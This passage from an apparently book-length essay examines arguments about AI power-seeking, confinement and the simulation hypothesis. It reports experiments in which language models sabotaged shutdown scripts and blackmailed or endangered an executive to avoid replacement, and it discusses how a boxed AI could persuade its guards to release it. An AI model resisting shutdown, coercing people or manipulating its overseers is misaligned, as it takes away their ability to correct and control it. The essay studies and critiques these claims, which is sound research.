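In 2021 Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. For example, suppose a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. If the four outcomes are given values at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the machine does best by staying on for three out of four such goals. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the proportion rises to 99 out of 100.

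In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad, who also criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, mainly objects that results of this type don't establish the claim that doomsday writers need. Even if some kind of power would help an agent, the agent may not pursue it, and an agent that does pursue power may not pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few people devote their lives to getting it, and even fewer steal to get it.

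The comparison with people isn't entirely reassuring, because people hold back partly out of conscience and partly out of fear of prison, and a superintelligence might have neither. But the theorem doesn't support that claim, which is about what particular machines will be like. Developers train systems on human writing and reward some kinds of behaviour, rather than choosing goals at random. This training might make a drive for power more or less likely than it would be in a machine with random goals.

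Even random goals may not produce all the behaviour on Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found a tendency to leave less to chance, to keep its present desires and to choose options that leave more choices open later. He didn't find a general tendency towards the other behaviour on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give Bostrom only weak support.

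The definition also doesn't explain what it is to "promote" a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires such an account. One natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that depends on what the action is compared with. Disabling the switch improves the orchid's chances compared with doing nothing, but it might not do so compared with asking the owners to leave the machine running. An agent with many ways to reach its goal could choose a harmless one, so it will not necessarily use every means that would help.

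Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Arepo, who says he isn't an expert, finds the concept so murky that it may never have made any real predictions, and he suspects that nobody can repair it. That seems too harsh. Researchers have tested one of the concept's predictions, that a system never told to preserve itself will sometimes try to avoid shutdown when shutdown would interrupt its task.

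### Experiments on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that its computer would shut down when it requested the next problem. The model could finish the work only by tampering with the shutdown program. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow it. In a later paper with more models and different instructions, Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade reported sabotage in up to 97 per cent of runs.

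This looks much like the orchid machine, but the models may have resisted because their instructions were unclear rather than because they were trying to survive. They were told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which mattered more. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated a similar set-up in 2025, the resistance disappeared once the instructions stated that accepting shutdown took priority. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it for every model. A machine that prevents people from switching it off because it has misunderstood them is still dangerous, but the problem is easier to fix.

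Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models cancelled an emergency call that would have saved the executive's life.

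The researchers had closed off most other ways for the models to avoid replacement, so these percentages don't indicate how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, since a model that was only playing along should have been at least as willing to blackmail when it thought nothing was at stake. But the model may also have learned that evaluators reward good behaviour, which could explain the lower rate when it thought it was being tested.

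A 2026 study, *The Hot Mess of AI*, is more awkward for Bostrom. Alexander Hägele and his colleagues asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers defined a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Variance is inconsistent error, like that of a clock that is fast one day and slow the next, while bias is error in a consistent direction. On every task they measured, models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some settings but less so in others.

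A system whose mistakes are this inconsistent is poorly suited to carrying out a long secret plan, though it could still cause an accident. But the study measured errors on set tasks, not attempts to gain power, and training may make future systems more consistent. Together, the experiments support a modest form of instrumental convergence. Systems that nobody built to protect themselves sometimes do so when they have a task to finish. But whether they do depends heavily on what people tell them, which we wouldn't expect from the argument for extermination.

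### Whether people could stop it

Premise 5 is often presented as a consequence of superintelligence. *The Problem*, an essay by writers who think advanced AI could end humanity, describes a superintelligent system as one that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including the economic, scientific and military. But military capacity requires tanks and factories as well as plans, so a machine could surpass every general in strategic skill without yet having an army.

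In chess, a large enough starting advantage can outweigh greater skill. The best programs would beat any human in an even game, but a competent amateur would beat them if they started without their queen and both rooks. People start with nearly all the resources, since they control the power stations, the mines and the computers on which the machine runs. The machine would have to gain some of these by trickery or be given them.

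People might hand control to machines because they come to depend on them, as Warwick argued. He first made the point about automated defences, which neither side could safely switch off, and then extended it to the internet. He wrote that the internet was already impossible to switch off because it is too big and people are too dependent on it, and he expected people to lose control of it altogether as they gave it more intelligence.

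People may be able to switch off a machine even when they depend on it. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access for five days during mass protests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, but the country carried on. Because switching off such a machine is disruptive, people may refuse to do it until the danger is obvious. That would be too late if the machine waits until it is strong before turning on people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Governments can limit the disruption by maintaining other ways of running hospitals, banks and defences. This costs money, but nothing about machine intelligence prevents it.

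As another precaution, Chalmers proposes creating AI in a simulated world inside a computer, where it could act freely without affecting anything outside. He calls the ideal version a *leakproof singularity*. It reverses the situation in *The Matrix*, because people would be running the simulation that confines the machine. People could observe the AI's behavior and release it only if it proved benign.

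A perfectly sealed world would be pointless, because its makers would have to look inside to learn anything, and whatever they saw would affect them. If they could also talk to the machine, it could offer to cure diseases and save people who would otherwise die in the coming months. A superintelligence that understood human psychology would know how to persuade them, and Chalmers concludes that it would get out if it wanted to.

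In 2002, Yudkowsky ran a small test of whether an AI could persuade people to let it out of confinement. He played the AI in two typed conversations with people who were sure they wouldn't release it, and both did. He never published the conversations, and two volunteers are very weak evidence about guards in general, though an AI more intelligent than a human might be more persuasive than he was.

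Information can leak inwards as well. Chalmers argues that a superintelligence could use a collection of human texts to work out how its observers think, and then behave in ways that would make them want to release it, even if it never spoke to them directly. So the observers would have to keep such texts from it and remove every hint that someone had designed its world, and it might still find clues they had missed.

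The claim that a superintelligence would certainly escape may be too confident, because it assumes that any guard could be persuaded by something the machine says. Perhaps nothing it said would persuade ten guards if they all had to agree and each saw only part of its output. But such strict rules would make the machine less useful, and its owners would be under pressure to relax them.

Early systems might be only slightly more intelligent than people, and Chalmers thinks confining them to a simulation is worthwhile even if the confinement is imperfect. It would give people time to study the machines before deciding whether to release them. If people didn't like what they found, they could slow the simulation down while they worked on something else. He thinks switching it off might be unacceptable, because that would be a form of genocide if the machines inside were conscious.

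Developers have not followed this plan. They train language models on enormous collections of human writing, so by Chalmers's standards the information leaks in during training. They also talk to the models constantly and connect many of them to the internet.

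## Whether a simulated life would be illusory or bad, and whether we already live one

Chalmers would confine dangerous machines to a simulated world, much as the machines in *The Matrix* confine people. He believes that Neo, the film's hero, is right about most of what he sees and touches in his simulated world, and that a life in a simulation can be roughly as good as one outside it. This contradicts the film's DVD case, which calls Neo's world "a hoax", and the seemingly obvious view that anyone who grew up in such a world would be wrong about almost everything.

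### Demons and vats

The worry is older than computers. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes wrote that he had often dreamt he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was in bed, and that he knew no sure way to tell waking from sleeping. He thought some knowledge would survive this doubt, since two and three make five even in a dream. He then imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about the sky, the earth and even arithmetic. Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2002), the studio's collection of essays on the film, compares Neo's situation to this one. Later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a living brain in a vat. A computer sends the brain the signals it would get from a body, and adjusts them whenever the brain tries to move.

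Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, gives the sceptical argument in roughly this form, using Tucson, Arizona, as his example:

1. I don't know that I'm not in a simulation.
2. If I'm in a simulation, I'm probably not in Tucson.
3. Therefore I don't know that I'm in Tucson.

The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people believe about the world around them. Premise 1 is hard to deny, because any test would take place inside the simulation, where the computer could supply whatever result the person expected.

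Putnam, whose argument about rocks Bishop later adapted, claimed in 1981 that people can rule out being brains in vats just by thinking about what words mean. In his view, a word refers to something only if its users have the right kind of contact with that thing. A brain that has always been in a vat has never had contact with real brains or vats, only with the computer's versions of them. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking about simulated brains in simulated vats. The brain is not a simulated one, so the thought is false. The thought is also false for an ordinary person who has never been in a vat, so nobody who has spent a whole life in either situation can have this thought and be right.

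Chalmers calls this argument a "red herring". He agrees that he can rule out being in *the* Matrix, since that name refers to a particular system in a film he has seen, but he can't rule out being in some other simulation. He defines "envatted" as having a mind that gets its inputs from a simulated world and sends its outputs back to it. He thinks this is a general term that, like "friend" and "philosopher", means the same inside a simulation as outside. If so, a brain in a vat can think "I am envatted" and be right, so this argument doesn't refute the sceptical one.

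Putnam's argument does not help someone whom machines kidnapped and put in a vat last night. She has had contact with real brains all her life, so if she thinks she has become a brain in a vat, she is right.

### Tables made of bits

Chalmers accepts premise 1 and attacks premise 2. He argues that to say we are in a simulation is to make a claim about what the world is made of and where it came from, and that such a claim doesn't imply that tables or Tucson don't exist. He divides it into three parts:

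- Computation underlies the particles and forces that physicists study.
- Beings outside our space and time created the physical world.
- Our minds are outside the physical world but interact with it.

Each part resembles something people have seriously believed. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that the universe is fundamentally a kind of computer, many religious people believe in a creator outside space and time, and Descartes believed in a non-physical mind. None of these beliefs implies that there are no tables. When physicists discovered quantum mechanics, they still believed in tables but changed their minds about what tables are. Chalmers thinks that if we discovered we were in a simulation, we should likewise conclude that tables exist and consist of bits.

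One objection is that a simulation of a thing isn't the thing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers answers that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physics, no matter what carries it out or whether somebody meant it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must also produce the experiences of the people inside in the right way. If nobody inside perceives anything, it is merely a simulation. On this view, a simulated storm does wet the people who live in the simulation, in the only sense of "wet" they have ever used, although it leaves the programmer dry.

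Chalmers says Neo is right when he thinks he has hair, even though his body outside the Matrix is bald. Neo learned the word "hair" inside the Matrix and uses it for something there, which he does have. This is close to Putnam's idea about reference, although Chalmers argues for it differently. Chalmers also says that Neo can be out in the sun even though his brain is in the dark. Similarly, if Descartes was right about the soul, people can be out in the sun even though no sunlight falls on their minds.

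In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers's argument that simulated objects are real depends on the claim that a photon is whatever does what photons do. Someone who thinks a table must fill a region of space, and not just behave as if it did, will conclude that Neo has never seen a table. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers (2024) replies to the philosophers Terence Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who deny that the objects in a simulation would be real.

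Gaultier (2023) suggested in a talk at the Collège de France that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much. Chalmers admits that people in a simulation would be wrong about some deep matters, for instance if they thought particles were the most basic things there are. Gaultier argues that if their ordinary beliefs are true for the reasons Chalmers gives, then so are their beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality, even though they might be completely ignorant of it. Chalmers could reply that "fundamental", like "friend", keeps its meaning inside a simulation, so these beliefs are false. But he would then need a principled way to decide which words change their meaning.

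Even if Chalmers is right about tables, the inhabitants of the Matrix may be wrong about other things. If the machines started the simulation recently, with history books already in it, its inhabitants are wrong about the past. If the machines interfere, the inhabitants have less control over their lives than they think. Chalmers compares Neo with the hero of *The Truman Show*, who doesn't know that his town is a television set and his neighbours are actors. Truman's tables are ordinary tables, but Chalmers thinks he is much more deceived than someone who has always lived in a simulation. This seems right, and it suggests that the most important beliefs are about other people. Neo has true beliefs about his friends, who have minds and live in pods like his. But he doesn't know that machines rule him and farm his body, and his true beliefs about everyday things do little to make up for that.

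### The captive who remembers another world

Chalmers's defence of Neo applies only to people who have always lived in a simulation. Chalmers considers a man who spends most of his life outside and then, without realising it, enters a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas and gambles. The man believes he is in Las Vegas, but he is really in a laboratory. His belief is false because he learned the name "Las Vegas" in the outside world, where it refers to a city in Nevada. His other new beliefs about his surroundings are also false, but he is still right about where he grew up and about there being water in the oceans.

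In a takeover like the one Warwick predicted, this would apply to the first captives. Suppose machines put a thirty-year-old woman in a pod, erase her memory of the war and give her a simulated version of her old house. When she stands in the kitchen and thinks "I'm at home", she is wrong. If she later has a daughter who grows up in the simulation, the daughter may be right when she thinks the same thing there. The two could discuss the kitchen without noticing any difference.

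It is harder to say whether the mother is right later on. Chalmers says that a person's idea of reality is anchored to the world in which she has lived most of her life. Taken literally, this means that the anchor moves soon after the mother's sixtieth birthday, when she has spent more than half her life inside, and "I'm at home" becomes true although nothing in the pod or the simulation has changed. More plausibly, the meaning shifts gradually, and for many years it is unclear whether she is right. Cypher's case is even stranger, because he grew up in the Matrix, spent nine years outside and wants to return without his memories. His early words referred to things in the simulation, so after his return he might be right to say that the steak exists, although he now says it doesn't.

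### Nozick's experience machine

Whether a life is illusory is a separate question from whether it is bad, since a life full of true beliefs could still be bad and some deceived people are happy. Nozick's experience machine illustrates the difference. In the version he published in 1989, friendly beings from another galaxy offer people a machine that can give them any experience they want, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. Users choose their experiences in advance, enter for life, and forget having done so. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

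Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person who lives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people's refusal to enter the machine doesn't prove hedonism false, since a majority can be wrong about what is good. The argument has to be that people refuse because they care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation for why they care is that reality does matter.

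Nozick's machine also differs from the Matrix in ways that affect the answer. The machines in the film have conquered humanity, while Nozick's aliens are friendly. The people in the film's pods meet one another, but the admirers in Nozick's machine may be only effects on the user's brain. On Chalmers's view, a virtual friend is a friend only if it has a mind, so someone alone in the machine who believes that his wife loves him may be wrong in a way that Neo isn't.

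### Testing the intuition

People may also refuse because they like things to stay as they are, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man tells you that your brain has mistakenly been in an experience machine all your life and asks whether you would like to leave.

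De Brigard put versions of this question to 72 American undergraduates, who heard different things about their lives outside:

| What the students heard about life outside | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 per cent |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13 per cent |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50 per cent |

In another version, De Brigard added that life outside the machine was not at all like the one participants knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay. If people cared only about reality, nearly everyone should have left in every version. He concluded that people dislike giving up the life they know, whether real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life already find meaning in them.

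The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 per cent figure as evidence of status quo bias, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which there was a strong reason to stay. The other results are more informative but very imprecise, because each group had about 24 students, so 54 per cent was 13 people. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. Wanting to keep your friends isn't a bias, and in his own test 71 per cent chose to stay. *Experience machine experiments*, a later survey by Dan Weijers, followed up Smith's point about relationships.

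Weijers had already made a more careful attempt in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), giving seven versions of the story to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who answered Nozick's original question, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

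In the version meant to be least biased, students advised a stranger called Boris. He has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Since he is equally used to both, neither is the status quo. Of the 77 students who read this version, 55 per cent said he should choose the machine.

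Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points, from 16 to 55 per cent. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, had argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's offer. By his own breakdown, however, dividing Boris's past equally accounted for only about 12 of those points, so status quo bias seems to be real but explains less than a third of the increase. Another 12 points came from asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 from removing distractions in the original story.

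The philosopher Richard Rowland noticed that Boris has a strong reason to choose the machine, because life there is far more enjoyable. A student could think that reality matters and still decide that the extra pleasure matters more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland therefore made Boris's two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online. Seventy-three of them (90 per cent) chose reality.

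The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland had anticipated the complaint. He asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. He also expected indifferent people to pick the two lives about equally often. Even if all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, and another eight indifferent people chose reality, 65 out of 81, or 80 per cent, would still have preferred reality.

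Choosing reality in Rowland's story involves no loss of pleasure, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. His result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but not of how much. Together with Weijers's result, it suggests that many people would give up reality for a large enough gain in pleasure, but not without one. This contradicts Warwick's view that only how a life feels from the inside matters, though some people might still choose a sufficiently pleasant Matrix.

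### Consent and captivity

Warner Bros.'s collection includes *What's So Bad About Living in The Matrix?*, an essay by the philosopher James Pryor. According to Warner Bros., he argues that the worst thing about living there is political. The people in the pods would be unable to do things that most of us value being able to do, and this would matter more than any limit on what they know or what their world is made of.

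We can test this by changing one feature of the film at a time. Suppose that people have defeated the machines, run the Matrix themselves by democratic vote, and may leave whenever they like. Their world is made of the same bits as Neo's, but there is little left to object to. Now suppose the machines abolish the simulation and keep people on Warwick's farms, fully aware. That is at least as bad as the film. The horror seems to depend much more on who is in charge than on whether the world is simulated.

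Another contributor, Iakovos Vasiliou, imagines a benevolent Matrix and a terrible situation on Earth. He argues that people who entered the Matrix would have a better chance of achieving what they value most, rather than giving it up. A person who wants to raise children or compose music might be able to do so there but not in a ruined city. Hubert and Stephen Dreyfus, however, think the real problem is that a programmed world limits creativity, since nobody inside can create a way of life that the programmers didn't allow for. How much it does so depends on the program, since one that fixed only the laws of physics would limit its inhabitants no more than physics limits us.

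How a person enters a simulation and what she knows about it also matter. The table applies Chalmers's account of true belief to five cases.

| Case | Chosen? | Does the person know? | Beliefs about surroundings | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening in virtual reality | Yes | Yes | Mostly true | The user |
| Nozick's machine for life | Yes | Not once inside | Many false, at least at first | Nobody inside |
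| Adult whom machines capture and deceive | No | No | Many false, at least at first | The captors |
| Neo before his release | No | No | Mostly true | The machines, or rebels |
| Cypher after his bargain | Yes | Not once inside | Unclear | The machines |

Putting someone in a simulation is much less wrong if she chose to enter it, even if she then forgets choosing. A patient under anaesthetic can't object during an operation either, but she has consented to it. However, the surgeon has to wake her up, whereas someone who enters Nozick's machine for life gives up every later chance to change her mind. Cypher's position is worse, because he lets machines that treat people as crops decide whether he can ever leave.

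Imposed immersion is wrong even if the captive enjoys it. People who don't know they have rulers haven't accepted them, even if, as Warwick thought, a pleasant dream would leave them no reason to resist. Concealment makes captivity worse, because the captives can't protest or plan an escape. Captivity would still be wrong if the machines left everyone alone. Political philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never gives orders, because the master could start at any time.

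### Bostrom's fraction

Neo could not tell from inside that he was in a simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that we can still say something about the odds that we are in one. His *simulation argument* concerns what he calls ancestor simulations, in which a very advanced civilisation simulates the whole mental history of people like its forebears. The simulated people's brains are part of the program and, unlike Neo, they have no bodies in pods.

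Suppose there are C civilisations at about our level, each with H people on average before it becomes advanced enough to run such simulations. A share p of them reaches the technology and uses it, and each of those runs N simulations on average, with H people in each. The number of simulated people is then CpNH, and the number of unsimulated people is CH. The fraction of all these people who are simulated is

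f = CpNH ÷ (CpNH + CH) = pN ÷ (pN + 1)

If only one civilisation in 10,000 runs simulations (p = 0.0001) and each runs a million (N = 1,000,000), then pN = 100 and

f = 100 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.99

About 99 per cent of people with experiences like ours would then be simulated. If N stays at a million, the fraction falls to a half when p is one in a million, and to about 1 per cent when p is one in a hundred million.

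Bostrom thinks N could be far higher than a million. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and he counts 100 billion people who have lived 50 years each. He puts the total for all human thought at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His own figures give about ten times that, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate all human thought tens of thousands of times every second.

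If N is enormous, f can be small only if p is very close to zero. Bostrom divides p into the share of civilisations that reach the technology and the share of those that care to use it. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach the technology.
2. Almost none of those that reach it run many ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

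He doesn't claim to know which. In the paper he recommends dividing one's confidence roughly equally among them.

The first alternative sounds like a doomsday prediction, and Bostrom thinks a dangerous technology would be its most natural cause. But extermination by superintelligent machines wouldn't necessarily make it true in the sense the formula requires. If the machines survived, built enormous computers and became curious about their makers, they could run the simulations themselves, and they would then count towards p even if no humans were left. To keep f low, a catastrophe would have to stop both people and machines from running simulations.

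The second alternative requires nearly all advanced civilisations to forbid such simulations or see no use for them. Bostrom asks elsewhere how anyone could justify making a world in which children die of AIDS. But a ban would have to work almost everywhere, because a single civilisation that ignored it could run a very large number of simulations. Advanced civilisations also would not need simulations for entertainment if they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly.

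### What the argument assumes

Bostrom takes substrate independence for granted, but he needs only a modest version of it. He assumes that a program would be conscious if it copied a brain in enough detail, perhaps down to each synapse, not that any program which behaves like a person is conscious. If Searle is right, even a detailed copy isn't enough. Simulated people would have no experiences, and anyone who has a toothache could conclude that she isn't one of them. She might still have a living brain in a vat, but there would probably be far fewer of those, since each needs care and feeding. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith sets aside whether our beliefs would be true in a simulation and argues that we have no good reason to think we might be in one. Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, maintains that we can't rule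 it out.

The step from "most people like us are simulated" to "we are probably simulated" requires what Bostrom calls a *bland indifference principle*. If a person knows that a fraction f of people with experiences like hers are simulated, and has no information about which group she is in, her confidence that she is simulated should equal f. Bostrom compares this to a case where 99 per cent of the population has a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. A person who hasn't been tested should be 99 per cent confident that she has it. He adds that if everyone bet on being simulated, almost everyone would win.

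He says this is weaker than the assumption behind Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument, which requires people to reason as if they were a random sample of everyone who will ever live, even though they know roughly when they live. His principle applies only to people who don't know which group they belong to.

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson distinguishes five things the principle could mean. He argues that two of these are false, two others don't lead to Bostrom's conclusion, and the last does so only with a further assumption that we have no reason to believe. Some philosophers think that seeing a real tree gives a person better evidence than seeing a simulated one, even if she can't tell them apart. If they are right, people outside simulations do have information about which group they are in. This reply is unsatisfying, because a simulated person could offer it with the same confidence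 and be wrong.

Another objection is that everything we know about computers comes from the world we see. If that world is a simulation, the laws of physics outside it may be quite different, and our estimate of N would be worthless. A defender can reply that either we are already in a simulation, or our physics is the real physics and the estimate stands.

The formula also assumes that civilisations have the same number of people on average whether or not they go on to run simulations. Suppose the civilisations that run simulations had, before doing so, only a thousandth as many people as the others. In the example above, the number of simulated people per unsimulated person would fall from 100 to 0.1, and f would fall from 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki published a patch in 2011. It needs an extra assumption about how much populations can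 differ, and there is no evidence about that because nobody has observed another civilisation.

### The physics of a simulated universe

Two 2025 papers use physics to argue that we are not in a simulation. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated the energy a computer would need to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, or the Earth in just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found the energy requirements impossible to meet or astronomically large in all three cases, and concluded that only a universe with very different physics could simulate ours.

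It is fair to assume that the simulators' universe is like ours when arguing against ancestor simulations, because the simulators are supposed to be simulating their own past, though the assumption would be questionable in general. But Bostrom had already agreed that nobody could simulate the entire universe down to the quantum level. He proposed that the simulators keep track of brains and fill in other details only when someone looks. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, and if a person noticed a mistake, they could edit her memory or go back a few seconds and try again. They could also leave out neutrinos, as long as the neutrino detectors gave plausible readings.

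Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and their colleagues use Gödel's theorem and related results to argue that no set of computational rules can capture every truth about the physical world. They conclude that a complete account of it needs something beyond computation, so a computer couldn't simulate it. But a simulation has to produce events, not prove every truth about them. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine which squares on a grid turn on or off. No program can work out for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet any laptop can run the game. Physics could likewise raise questions that no program can answer and still be simulated by a computer.

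Bostrom's shortcuts also pose a problem for Chalmers, whose claim that most of our beliefs would be true is about a *perfect* simulation. In his essay on the film, he considers a simulation that creates rooms and cities only as people reach them, and one that leaves out microscopic physics. He concludes that people in the first would be right about nearby things but wrong about distant ones, and that people in the second might have false scientific beliefs. An ancestor simulation that used Bostrom's shortcuts to save computation would have both faults. If we are in one, our beliefs about tables may be true, while much of what we believe about atoms and distant galaxies is false.

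### Switching off the simulation

Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, from about the same time, lists ways humanity might come to an end, including nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence, and the possibility that we live in a simulation and someone shuts it down. A shutdown would fit his definition of an existential catastrophe because everyone would die at once and humanity would lose its whole future. It could happen without a war, disease or hostile machine inside the simulation, and nobody inside could resist it or see it coming.

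One possible reason for a shutdown, which bears directly on the singularity, is that our simulation would need too much computing power. Simulating our present computers would take very little, but Bostrom notes that as we build more and faster ones, simulating them might take more than simulating our brains. Simulating a civilisation that ran its own ancestor simulations would take still more. He suggests that if the simulators didn't have enough computing power for this, we should expect them to end the simulation just as we were about to become that advanced.

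De Garis's estimates show how much computing power the simulation might need. At 10¹⁷ operations a second each, eight billion brains perform about 10²⁷ operations a second. His hand-held device would process 10⁴⁰ bits a second. If simulating one bit takes one operation, simulating that device would take more than ten trillion times as much computing power as simulating the brains of everyone alive. On this view, an intelligence explosion could end the world even if the machines were perfectly friendly.

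All of this depends on guesses about the simulators. They may have started the simulation to see what happens when a species builds superintelligence, in which case they would be very unlikely to stop it before finding out. They might also slow it down or pause it instead of ending it. We would not notice, just as the people in Hutter's simulated world would not notice a change of speed, so only a permanent shutdown would be a catastrophe.

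The economist Robin Hanson suggested that people who might be in a simulation should try to be entertaining, so that the simulators would keep it running. Bostrom advises carrying on as usual, because ordinary scientific study of our world is the best guide to how any simulators have set it up. He thinks we might hope to be in a simulation, since that would make it less likely that nearly every civilisation like ours dies out. But if simulators tend to switch off worlds that are about to become advanced, he says, the best hope is that advanced civilisations hardly ever run simulations.

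## Films, religious prophecy and the probability of doom

Most people first heard in a film that they might live in a simulation or that machines might rise up against them. Eden separates these "pulp" singularities from scientific hypotheses, which come with reasons that other people can check. In *Terminator*, a malevolent system called Skynet sends robots to gun people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm people for electricity. Eden thinks such films have made "singularity" the name of a modern golem story, with an army of hostile robots in place of the clay giant.

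### Plots as evidence and plots as targets

Studios make films that they expect people to buy tickets for, whether the events in them are likely or impossible, so a film's existence is no evidence of how likely its events are. But a detailed story can make events seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 115 professional forecasters one of two questions. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations, which made a better story because the invasion gave the break a cause. The second group's estimates were typically more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

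The biological weapons and drones in *AI 2027* may have a similar effect on readers.

People may also underrate some dangers because they are hard to picture, so a prediction that stirs little feeling may still be true. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people could now produce far more than they could imagine. Human extinction, unlike the destruction of a city, cannot be recorded on camera. Mudd argues that losing control of a superintelligence remains an abstraction, while the people speeding up AI describe cured diseases and cities in space in rich detail.

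Good advised his readers to take science fiction seriously. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, accepts that fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can offer valid foresight. A film can show that an outcome is conceivable, or draw attention to an assumption nobody had noticed, but estimating the outcome's probability requires other evidence.

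The opposite mistake is to refute a film's plot as if it were an author's argument. Eden complains that critics have done this even to authors who carefully distanced themselves from the films, citing articles in the Guardian and Ars Technica. Grba comes close to it himself. He attributes to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the premise that any intelligent agent will tend to dominate, because natural selection shaped animals to use intelligence that way. He then objects that software with a fixed goal couldn't invent the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's paperclip maker seeks power only as a means to making paperclips.

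Similarly, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) introduces the warnings of September 2026 as the latest version of a scenario from the *Terminator* films. It argues that people still controlled the AI systems that escaped this year, and had encouraged their behaviour and stopped watching them. Even if that is right, it concerns existing systems, which Coxon and Hubinger had both said could not cause extinction.

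A few authors do predict what the films show. Warwick endorsed the idea of machines using humans as batteries, while Bostrom rejected it, so the objections from physics count against Warwick but not Bostrom.

### The charge of religion

The Los Angeles Times also quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND. He says that estimates of extinction risk look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on critical assumptions that nobody can test. Scholars of religion have compared such predictions with prophecy in more detail.

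Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to the movement that grew up around Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his case. He compared the two men's popular books with Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, including Revelation, 1 Corinthians, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, and found the same structure in both:

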